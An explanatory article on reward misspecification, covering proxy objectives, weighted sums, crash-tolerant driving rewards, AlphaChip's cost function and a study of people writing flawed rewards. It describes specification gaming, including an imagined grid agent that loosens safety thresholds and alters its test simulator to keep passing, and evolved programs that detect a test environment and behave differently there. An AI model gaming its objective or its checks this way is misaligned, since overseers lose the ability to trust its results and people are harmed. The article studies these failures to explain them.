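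The factor 1/p arises because the designer has to write the objective before knowing which outcomes will be possible. Suppose outcomes fall into a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. To be safe, the proxy has to pick out an acceptable outcome in almost every group. If knowing the preferences about one group doesn't help predict the others, the designer has to supply separate information for each of about a million groups.

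With V† at 0.5 and ε at 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, which would fit in a small file. The requirement becomes impractical only if p or ε is far smaller, which Marklund and colleagues expect in realistic cases. They suggest that describing one outcome for an agent that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and that a safe objective would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These are guesses, and no one has measured p or ε for a real system.

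The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns how much the designer dislikes one blackout learns nothing about a second, almost identical one. Real preferences are not independent in this way. A second version of the theorem allows the agent to generalise perfectly within a group of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. In this version, p is the chance of reaching at least one outcome in the group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance may be no higher than for a single outcome, if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But if even one broad group, such as "the electricity grid works much as it does today", is almost always within reach, p is close to 1 and the factor of millions disappears.

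Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined agent that manages the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the software passes regular tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces shutdowns, and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Its score improves as the grid moves closer to a catastrophic blackout. A designer could add a rule against either trick, but the researchers think there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

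Their theorem on limiting an agent's capability applies even to proxies with very little information. It guarantees that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them.

### Nine flawed objectives

The theorems don't show how often a flawed objective does harm in the AI systems that people actually train, or how the harm begins. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated tasks. A reinforcement-learning policy had to control some of the cars on a road; set the level of social distancing during a COVID-19 epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas; play Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots enemies; or give insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes.

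For each task, the researchers defined a true reward, which represented designer utility, and one or more flawed proxies. Some proxies included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly. Others measured the wrong thing, and one measured the right thing in only part of the road network. The researchers trained policies of different sizes on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. Depending on the task, the largest model had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

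| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of flaw | Did true reward fall as models grew? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Wrong weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near a merge | Restricted scope | Yes | Yes |
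| Epidemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Epidemic | No political cost | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Staying alive with little shooting instead of game score | Wrong measure | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost of treatment | Wrong measure | Yes | No |

True reward fell for one of the four proxies that had wrong weights, three of the four that measured the wrong thing, and the only one that had restricted scope. These counts cannot show how common such failures are, because the researchers chose the tasks and invented the flaws. A slightly larger or smaller error in a weight might also have changed the result.

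The epidemic proxy without a political cost is the closest to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because it leaves out one of three things the designer wants. Larger models imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care admissions and the average level of restrictions low, which was good for health and the economy. But acting early also meant imposing strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection, which added to the political cost in the true reward.

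In the insulin task, larger models reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger models' treatment cost more overall. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units, so the larger models must have used more than 4,200 extra units for every visit they prevented. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whose preferences define the true reward. Pan and colleagues had in mind a patient who would choose the cheapest treatment, but a richer or well-insured patient might prefer the safer one.

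The second Riverraid proxy shows that agents can still achieve something the objective leaves out. The proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger models shot less, but they also flew better and survived longer, which earned them points for passing checkpoints, so the score rose along with the proxy. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could stay alive without moving.

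### The car that never merged

The clearest sudden change happened on a simulated highway where cars join from a slip road. The policy controlled some of the joining cars, and simulated human drivers controlled the rest. The true reward favoured a short average commute, while the proxy favoured a high average speed. Small models let their cars merge, which slowed highway traffic slightly, but larger models stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there.

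An invented example shows why keeping cars from merging can score well when the objective is average speed. Suppose that 18 cars are on the highway and 2 are waiting to join. If the 2 cars merge, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second. If they stay put, the other 18 can travel at 25, and the average speed across all 20 rises to 22.5. Over one kilometre, merging gives everyone a journey of 50 seconds. Without merging, 18 cars take 40 seconds, but the other 2 never arrive. Once those 2 have taken more than 140 seconds, the average journey time exceeds 50 seconds, and it keeps rising as they wait.

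Average speed hides the harm of a long wait because a stopped car counts as zero however long it has been there, whereas its commuting time keeps growing. The two measures agree well while all the cars are moving, which is probably why average speed looks like a reasonable substitute for commuting time.

Pan and colleagues use the term "phase transition" for a change in which, above a certain model size, the policy switches to a different strategy, the proxy reward jumps and the true reward drops sharply. Four of the five harmful proxies produced a phase transition. A developer who tested only models below the threshold would have seen little sign of trouble and could not have found it by projecting the trend to larger models. The researchers built detectors for such changes, with mixed results.

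Pan and colleagues also varied capability in ways other than model size, since a larger model isn't always more capable. In the traffic task, they rounded the accelerations the policy chose, then made the rounding finer so that the policy could control the cars more precisely. The proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. In the epidemic task, they tested more of the population, which gave the policy better information about infections. The proxy reward changed little, and the true reward fell slightly.

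The proxies were not obviously bad. For several policies, the researchers ran 30 trials and calculated the correlation between the two rewards. It was usually positive and often strong, even where optimisation did harm. The exception was average speed in the merging task, where the correlation was negative. Correlations also tended to be weaker in trained policies than in policies from the first 1 percent of training, so a designer who checked a proxy against a barely trained policy would have been too optimistic about it.

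Their table shows no harm from the Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, but it covers only the effect of model size. When the researchers trained an agent on that proxy for longer, the true reward first rose along with the proxy reward, then fell. The proxy included everything in the true reward, both survival and smooth movement, and only their relative weights were wrong.

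## What goes wrong when the terms are right but the weights are not?

An objective can include everything the designer wants and still make the optimiser trade too much of one thing for too little of another, as happened with one of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid proxies. This mistake is easy to make because a weight has no meaning until the designer fixes the unit and range of its attribute.

### Units and ranges

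Designers usually combine attributes in a weighted sum,

S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where aᵢ is the amount of attribute i and wᵢ is its weight. The weights work like exchange rates. One extra unit of attribute 1 makes up for losing w₁/w₂ units of attribute 2, so changing the unit of either attribute changes the rate.

Suppose a designer compares two delivery robots. Robot A takes 30 minutes and costs $4 per delivery, while robot B takes 20 minutes and costs $9. The designer gives time and money a weight of 1 each and picks the robot with the lower total.

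| How the designer measures time and cost | Robot A | Robot B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes and dollars | 30 + 4 = 34 | 20 + 9 = 29 | B |
| Hours and dollars | 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 | 0.33 + 9 = 9.33 | A |
| As fractions of 60 minutes and $10 | 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 | 0.33 + 0.90 = 1.23 | A |
| As fractions of 60 minutes and $50 | 0.50 + 0.08 = 0.58 | 0.33 + 0.18 = 0.51 | B |

Robot B saves 10 minutes for an extra $5, so it is the better choice only if a minute is worth more than 50 cents. The weights are the same in all four rows, but they make a minute worth $1 in the first, 1.7 cents in the second, 17 cents in the third and 83 cents in the fourth.

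Designers often rescale attributes to run from 0 to 1, as in the last two rows, so that units no longer matter, but the result then depends on the range used for rescaling. If the most expensive robot on the list sets the top of the price range, adding a $50 robot that nobody would buy can switch the choice from A to B.

A published reward function for CARLA, a driving simulator, gave 1 point for each metre of progress and multiplied collision damage by −0.00002. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reports that damage ran from 0 to 1. Wrecking the car therefore reduced the reward by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a damage scale from 0 to a million, the same weight would have made a wreck equivalent to losing 20 metres.

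A fixed weight also gives every unit of an attribute the same value. Suppose one taxi always stops halfway to the destination, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Both average half the possible progress, so they get the same score for progress, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

One proposal is to avoid weights by expressing every attribute in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which prices a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. Other attributes are harder to convert, such as breaking a traffic law, which can lead to a fine, lost time or prison.

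### Designs that no weights can select

Sometimes the design that someone wants cannot win under any weights. Suppose design A scores 9 for speed and 1 for safety, design B scores 1 and 9, and the design they want, C, scores 4 and 4. Switching from any of these designs to another cannot improve one attribute without worsening the other. All designs with this property make up the Pareto front.

If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the totals are 1 + 8w for A, 9 − 8w for B and 4 for C. The totals for A and B always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and C, the balanced design, never wins. As the designer raises w, the winner switches from B to A at w = 0.5. If C scored 6 on both attributes, it would win whenever w was between 3/8 and 5/8.

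On a graph of speed against safety, C lies below the straight line from A to B, where the front bends inwards. A weighted sum cannot select designs in these non-convex parts of the front. The designer could select C with another rule, such as maximising speed among designs that score at least 3 on safety. An agent that can toss a coin between A and B averages 5 on both attributes and doesn't need C, but someone building a single chip or lens has to choose one design.

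### How often may a car crash?

A reward function can rank outcomes in the right order and still have badly wrong weights. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the example of a car that earns 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. The order is sensible, but a car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is better than the 0 it would get for staying parked.

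Knox and colleagues used this kind of comparison to work out how many collisions a reward function tolerates. Write G for the total reward of a journey. They look for the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have the same average reward:

G(parked) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

At that point the car completes p/(1 − p) journeys for every crash. They assume that a crash happens halfway through a journey, so the car travels the length of p/(1 − p) + 0.5 journeys per collision.

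In one calculation, Knox and colleagues examine a reward function that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for crossing road junctions. The car loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 points for a collision, and gains 1 point for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that crossing takes 4 seconds and covers 20 metres. A car that never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds.

| Journey | Points for time | Points for outcome | Total |
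|---|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Stay parked | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Arrive | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |

This gives p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, or about 5.1 safe crossings per crash. Adding the half journey and multiplying by 20 metres gives one collision every 110 metres. Any car that crashes less often than this scores higher by driving than by staying put.

The result also depends on settings that do not look like weights, such as the time limit. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at junctions with a blocked view, so a parked car loses 3 points there instead of 1. If crossing still takes 4 seconds, the tolerated distance between collisions falls to 47 metres.

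Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, studied 10 in detail, and were able to compare crashing with staying parked in 9 of those. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway than to one that stayed parked. In CARLA, for example, half a kilometre of progress followed by a crash earned 501 points, while staying parked earned 0. The two exceptions were the junction reward function and one that tolerated a collision about every kilometre.

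Even the stricter of those two would favour driving with about 2,000 times as many collisions as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. That implies the drunk teenagers travel about 2,000 kilometres per collision. The junction reward function would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 points, instead of 10, to set the same standard for a car.

These distances depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine reward functions was for a racing game. The test also measures what a reward function allows, which may differ from how the trained car drives. In CARLA, crashing halfway still scores 500 points less than arriving, so a capable policy would score higher by avoiding the crash. The weights matter most when no safe journey is possible or when taking risks saves time.

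Researchers may choose small crash penalties because an untrained policy that is penalized heavily for each crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves.

### Laying out a computer chip

Chip designers also optimise a weighted sum in place of what they want. A chip contains large blocks called macros, such as memories, and many thousands or millions of small logic cells. Once the macros are in place, software positions the cells and routes the wires. Only then can engineers measure the timing, power and area of the finished design. *DiversePlace* (2026) explains that these measurements take too much computation to repeat throughout training, so it and similar methods optimise a quick estimate of wire length instead.

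In 2021 Google researchers published a reinforcement-learning system, now called AlphaChip, that places macros one at a time. It minimises a cost with three terms. With the weights that Google engineers recommended to outside testers, this is

cost = wire length + ½ · density + ½ · congestion

Density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and congestion measures how crowded the wiring is.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) independently compared AlphaChip with human experts, commercial software and simulated annealing, an older search method that makes random changes and keeps mostly the good ones. A journal accepted their revised study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025. The table shows two layouts of the same large processor.

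| | Simulated annealing | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Wire length term | 0.058 | 0.054 |
| ½ · density | 0.305 | 0.576 |
| ½ · congestion | 0.320 | 0.475 |
| **Cost (lower is better)** | **0.683** | **1.105** |
| Finished wire length, relative to AlphaChip's layout | 0.867 | 0.709 |
| Finished power, relative to AlphaChip's layout | 0.978 | 0.954 |
| Total lateness of signals, in clock periods | 45.5 | 15.4 |

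The human layout had a 62 percent higher cost but was better on every measure of the finished design. Its finished wires were 18 percent shorter, but its wire length term was only 0.004 lower. That term has twice the weight of the others, but its values are so small that density and congestion determine which layout has the lower cost.

A fixed weight is also a problem for congestion, which matters much more when there is no room for the wires than when there is. On the large designs, AlphaChip's layouts had lower congestion scores than the human ones, but software could route both with few or no rule violations. The human layouts had better finished results in five of the six cases.

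### How well does the cost predict the finished chip?

Cheng and colleagues also compared the costs of 30 AlphaChip layouts of a smaller processor, Ariane, with the finished results. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the layout with the lower cost is always better and 0 if cost does not predict which layout is better. Their 2023 study used 45-nanometre chip technology, and the update used a 7-nanometre research version.

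| Finished measure | Correlation with cost, 2023 study | Correlation with cost, update | Pairs ranked correctly, update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire length | 0.26 | 0.40 | 70% |
| Power | 0.05 | 0.32 | 66% |
| Area | −0.01 | 0.06 | 53% |
| Lateness of the slowest signal | 0.20 | 0.05 | 53% |
| Total lateness of signals | 0.05 | 0.09 | 55% |

With 30 layouts, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.13 in either direction. The cost was therefore somewhat useful for predicting wire length and power, but it had no clear link to timing or area in these data.

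Cost and total lateness agreed more closely in another set of results from the same study. The researchers trained AlphaChip nine times on Ariane, and in 31 of the 36 pairs of resulting layouts, the layout with the lower cost also had less total lateness. Nine runs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the correlation depends heavily on which layouts are compared. The two measures agreed less well across different methods. Simulated annealing achieved a lower cost than AlphaChip in six of nine test cases, while AlphaChip had less total lateness in six of nine.

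Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, tested six other layout methods on 20 circuits. Many of these methods minimise an estimate of wire length that counts only the wires between macros, and this estimate was only weakly related to the length of the finished wires. Estimates made after placing the cells predicted finished wire length well, but wire length was itself a poor guide to timing.

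On one version of the Ariane processor, the method with the longest wires had the best timing. The worst timing came from the method with the shortest wires, which used 17 percent less wire than the standard open-source software but had more than three times the total lateness. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the software adding fewer buffers, the small circuits that strengthen slow signals. Total wire length also gives every millimetre of wire the same weight, but a chip's speed depends on its slowest paths.

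### Google's reply

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean defended AlphaChip against the 2023 study in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They point out that AlphaChip's cost correlated positively with every measure of the finished design except area, which they treat as a fixed limit. They argue that weak correlations are common in machine learning and that language models learn successfully from the noisy task of guessing the next word. They also object that the study covered only one design and excluded layouts with a cost above 0.9, and that older chip technology probably needs different weights for density and congestion.

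The update resolves the objection about old technology, and the link with timing was still weak. However, it covers only one design and only layouts with a cost below 1.0. Leaving out the worst layouts tends to lower a correlation, but the correlation among good layouts matters because an optimiser has to choose among them. If the right weights change with the technology, as Goldie and colleagues suggest, designers have to recheck them for each new generation of chips.

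Google's best evidence is about finished layouts, not the cost function. In a blind test in 2020, engineers ranked layouts for 20 blocks of the company's AI chips by their final measurements. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1 with 4 ties. Google has since used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of chips. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the designs are confidential. The results are compatible with a weak correlation between the cost function and the final measurements, because a noisy score can still lead a search to good candidates, as in the earlier bell-curve example, even if it ranks the best ones poorly.

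Researchers are still looking for a better objective for chip placement. *Re2MaP* (2025) warns that rewarding small savings in wire length at each step often bunches the macros together and makes the finished chip worse. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the reward from experts' layouts, because quality also depends on things like power delivery and the space around each macro.

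### Choosing from a range of trade-offs

Designers can also avoid setting weights in advance by looking at several good solutions and choosing one. Radiotherapy planners do this when they have to give a tumour enough radiation while sparing nearby organs. In conventional planning, they set weights, look at the resulting plan, adjust the weights and try again. With multicriteria optimisation, the software calculates a set of plans on the Pareto front, and the planner moves between them to see how much improving one goal worsens the others.

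*Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy* compared plans for stomach cancer and found that multicriteria optimization reduced the median active planning time from 90.8 to 37.3 minutes. All the plans met the clinical requirements, and the multicriteria plans spared healthy tissue better. But they spread the dose less evenly over the target. The most heavily irradiated 2 percent of the target received at least 53.9 gray instead of 52.9, and the minimum dose received by 98 percent of the target fell from 49.7 to 49.1 gray.

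In *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment*, Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015) gave novices the harder task of planning treatment for 20 patients with head and neck cancer. Two specialists rated the novices' plans and the conventional clinical plans without knowing which were which. The researchers concluded that the novices could produce high-quality plans efficiently. However, the two sets of plans were made with different software, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing among trade-offs.

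This approach becomes harder as the number of attributes grows. Ten plans may cover the front for two attributes, but the same spacing could require 100,000 plans for six. The designer also sees only the attributes that the software calculates, so this approach doesn't add any that were left out.

Knox and colleagues describe methods that train a set of policies first and choose the weights later, which would let an operator respond to a change in fuel prices without retraining. Someone still has to set the weights before a self-driving car drives, because nobody can choose a trade-off every time it brakes, the way a doctor can choose a plan for each patient. That person can check the weights by comparing the rewards for a crash, a parked car and a safe arrival.

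## Why do competent designers write the wrong objective?

Competent designers usually write the wrong objective because a complete one would take more effort than it seems worth. They cover the cases they can think of, check that the result looks good enough, and stop. An optimiser then searches through the cases they did not think of. Experience with reinforcement learning doesn't reliably prevent this. When 30 people who had studied or used it wrote reward functions for a small grid puzzle, 16 wrote one that failed in some versions of the puzzle.

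### Good enough

Economists traditionally assumed that a decision-maker knows the possible outcomes of every option, can put a value on each outcome, and can work out which option is best. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), found no evidence that people can do this for any complex choice. His alternative, decision-making under limits of knowledge, time and computation, became known as bounded rationality.

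In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that is high enough, without calculating the chance of a better one. The acceptable price is an aspiration level, which tends to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. Accepting a good enough option saves a lot of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 of them when he looked for a good move instead of the best one.

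A designer can write an objective by imagining a few outcomes and adjusting the score until it ranks them sensibly. This would do little harm if the designer also chose the winning candidate. Simon distinguishes the options open to a person from the smaller set the person considers. A house seller, for example, can only accept an offer he has looked at. But an optimiser can select any candidate within its reach, including kinds the designer never compared.

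### Contracts with gaps

People face a similar problem when they write contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with complete contingent contracts, which would state what a worker or supplier receives for every action in every circumstance. Economists and lawyers regard such contracts as usually impossible to write. Even a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday is incomplete, because it does not cover rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop.

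| Why gaps remain | In a contract | In a reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight | The parties do not think of every circumstance | The designer does not think of every circumstance |
| Cost | Drafting a clause takes more effort than it seems worth | Engineering another term takes more effort than it seems worth |
| Technical limits | A court could not verify what happened | No known method can teach the agent that part of the task |
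| Planned revision | The parties expect to renegotiate | The designer expects to change the reward after seeing results |

Only the first row involves ignorance. Designers with good foresight may still leave gaps to save effort, and they can underestimate the risk of doing so. Suppose a designer thinks a robot has a one in a thousand chance of meeting some awkward case, which would cost $10,000. The expected loss is $10, so spending $100 of working time on a rule for it seems wasteful. But that estimate holds only if the robot behaves as the designer expects. If the awkward case raises the score, the search will favour robots that bring it about, and the expected loss could approach $10,000.

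Some omissions are deliberate. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued that paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than rewarding them for test scores, because the reward would draw effort away from goals that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. It is easy to reward speed but hard to reward consideration for other drivers, so a designer may have to reward speed less than would otherwise be best.

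Contracts work despite their gaps because the people who sign them share many unwritten expectations. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. If someone puts a vase in her path, she walks around it. Law and custom add an implied term about breakages to her contract, and she would expect blame or a bad reputation if she broke the vase. A robot that has learned only from a reward for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

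A general rule such as "change as little as possible" would not solve the problem, because nobody cares about the vase if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients and time is short. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that a robust solution will need AI systems that can consult human norms from outside the reward function. They argue by analogy and do not measure how often rewards fail.

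### Expertise that nobody wrote down

Experts may leave something out because it seems too obvious to mention. The computer scientist Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary search to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, as geologists do. His fitness function was a standard criterion in the field, based on how the waves line up. Lehman and colleagues report that the search found layouts with very high scores, which delighted the experimenters. A specialist then saw that the layouts were chaotic piles of angular rocks, and said they could not be a solution for "anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data".

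The criterion had presumably served geologists well because they used it to compare layouts that already looked geologically plausible. They had been trained to rule out the rest before calculating anything. The evolutionary search applied the criterion without this screening. Lehman and colleagues note that such failures can be useful because they prompt experts to state what they had taken for granted.

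### One patch after another

A designer who sees a bad result can add a rule against it, but the search may then find another route to a high score. Peter Krcah, a researcher in Prague, bred simulated creatures to jump, using a different simulator from Sims's. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres. Occasionally, the highest-scoring creature was a tall tower that stood still, because its centre of gravity was already high.

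Krcah then changed the score to the height gained by the block that started nearest the ground, so a motionless tower would score nothing. Some of the new winners were extremely tall and seemed to jump almost ten times as high as before. When he watched them, he saw a heavy "head" on a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and somersaulted, which swung the foot high into the air. The foot of a pole that turns upside down can rise by about the length of the pole, so being tall again raised the score.

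Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in self-copying computer programs, had to patch his experiment twice. He wanted to study how the programs evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he needed to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

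Copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria changed the inputs to follow the same random pattern as in the main environment, which slowed the rise but did not end it. Programs could copy faster by performing certain tasks, and some now performed them at random. A program that did a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could then do the task in the main environment.

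His second patch worked. He tracked copying speeds along each line of descent and, while the programs were running, deleted any that would have copied themselves faster than their ancestors. Unlike the first patch, this one did not rely on a single test to predict how a program would behave later.

### Thirty people and a small grid

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how often trained people write faulty reward functions. They first surveyed 24 experienced reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. Researchers on self-driving cars also told Knox how they had chosen the rewards in eight papers, and all had used trial and error.

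The researchers then watched 30 people design a reward function for an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent could move, eat or drink. Eating kept it from being hungry for one step, but it could eat only at the food and only when it was not thirsty. It had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step and had to return to the water to drink. The designer's measure of success was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry.

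Each participant chose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and a learning algorithm and its settings. The food and water moved to new corners each time a participant trained a new agent, so the reward function had to work for any layout. Sessions lasted an hour, and participants thought aloud as they worked. They received $40, with another $10 for the ten best agents.

Booth and colleagues judged each reward function by computing a near-optimal policy for it. They called the function valid for a layout if that policy kept the agent fed as well as a policy computed from the measure of success itself. The quality of the participants' training runs therefore did not affect the comparison. Of the 30 functions, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners.

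The participants could have matched the measure exactly with a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and every algorithm available to them could learn from that reward. Yet 97 percent of them added rewards or penalties for other things.

### Drinking for ever

Participant P25 explained that being neither hungry nor thirsty got 1 because it was the best state, and being both got −1 because it was the worst. P25 also thought being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger.

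| State | Measure of success | P25's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

Booth and colleagues found that the best policy for these numbers is to stay at the water and drink for ever. The numbers are plausible as a ranking of individual moments, but a reinforcement learning agent maximises their total over time.

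P25 used a four-by-four grid in which walls put opposite corners nine steps apart. An agent might start at the water, reach the food before becoming thirsty, eat until thirst stops it, and walk back. It would eat for ten steps on average, becoming thirsty on the last of them.

| Plan | Steps | P25's reward | Steps without hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Eat until thirsty | 10 | 8.65 | 10 |
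| Walk back | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Drink once | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Whole trip** | **29** | **2.65** | **10** |
| **Stay and drink instead** | **29** | **8.7** | **0** |

If drinking at every step keeps thirst away, as the bottom row assumes, the agent earns more than three times as much by never eating. The comparison even overstates what the agent would earn by going to the food, because in about six attempts out of ten it would become thirsty on the way and have to turn back.

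When the food is only three steps from the water, the same calculation gives about 0.4 points per step for making the trip and 0.3 for staying at the water. A designer who happened to test that layout might see the agent eat and conclude that the reward was sound.

Most participants reasoned as P25 did. In the recordings, 83 percent ranked states by how good they were, while only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up or how often the agent would visit a state. Another participant, P23, said it was a mistake to reward the agent for being hungry but not thirsty, because it would collect points at the water instead of looking for food. But P23's own function gave 0.5 points for that state and failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

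The study covers one task, and its participants were 17 doctoral students, five master's students, seven advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. Professionals given more than an hour might do better. But real tasks have far more than four states to score, and their designers rarely have an exact measure of success to copy.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Trial and error can also produce a reward function that works only with the algorithm used to test it, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. They used three standard algorithms to retest all the functions written by the 22 participants who had tried several and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. For 15 of the 22, a rejected function clearly beat the final choice with at least one algorithm. For instance, an agent using one of participant P20's rejected functions spent 138,092 steps without hunger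 over 5,000 training episodes, compared with 1,031 for P20's final choice with the same algorithm.

A participant who picked at random from four functions would often meet this criterion too, so the 15 cases do not prove that tuning was the cause. They do show that a function chosen with one algorithm may be a poor choice for another.

A larger set of computer experiments supports this. The researchers trained agents with 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the true measure. They then repeated the training with a different discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. Changing γ from 0.99 to 0.8 almost completely reshuffled the ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.07. One function did badly at 0.99 and at least four times as well at 0.8. Random variation between training runs would also lower such correlations, but the differences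 remained when the researchers repeated the most extreme comparisons 1,000 times.

### Bonuses that change the task

Designers add rewards along the way to guide learning, a practice called shaping. If the only reward came at the end of a long task, an untrained agent might never reach it by chance and so would have nothing to learn from.

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

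*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a university lecture (Klassen, 2016), illustrates the problem with a simple example. An agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. If it also gets a bonus of 3 points for each step forward, a step forward earns a net 2 points and a step back still loses 1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1 point, and an agent that repeats this long enough collects more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

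The obvious repair is to charge 3 points for each step back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general method. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see what this does to the total, write s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states the agent passes through. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

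[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term. Only −Φ(s₀) is left. If J(π) is the expected total for policy π without shaping, then with shaping it is

J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

The agent's policy doesn't affect where it starts, so shaping lowers every policy's total reward by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank.

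On the grid, this would mean rewarding a change in thirst instead of rewarding the agent for not being thirsty. If the potential is 1 when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is, and γ is 0.99, the agent gains 0.99 points when it quenches its thirst and loses 1 point when it becomes thirsty. It loses 0.01 points on each step that it remains free of thirst. The bonus still guides a thirsty agent to the water, but gives it no reason to stay there.

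The potentials cancel only if the final term vanishes. This happens when the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. It also happens when every episode ends in a state with a potential of zero. If a time limit stops the agent in any other state, the last potential remains in the sum, and the agent gains by being in a state with a high potential when time runs out.

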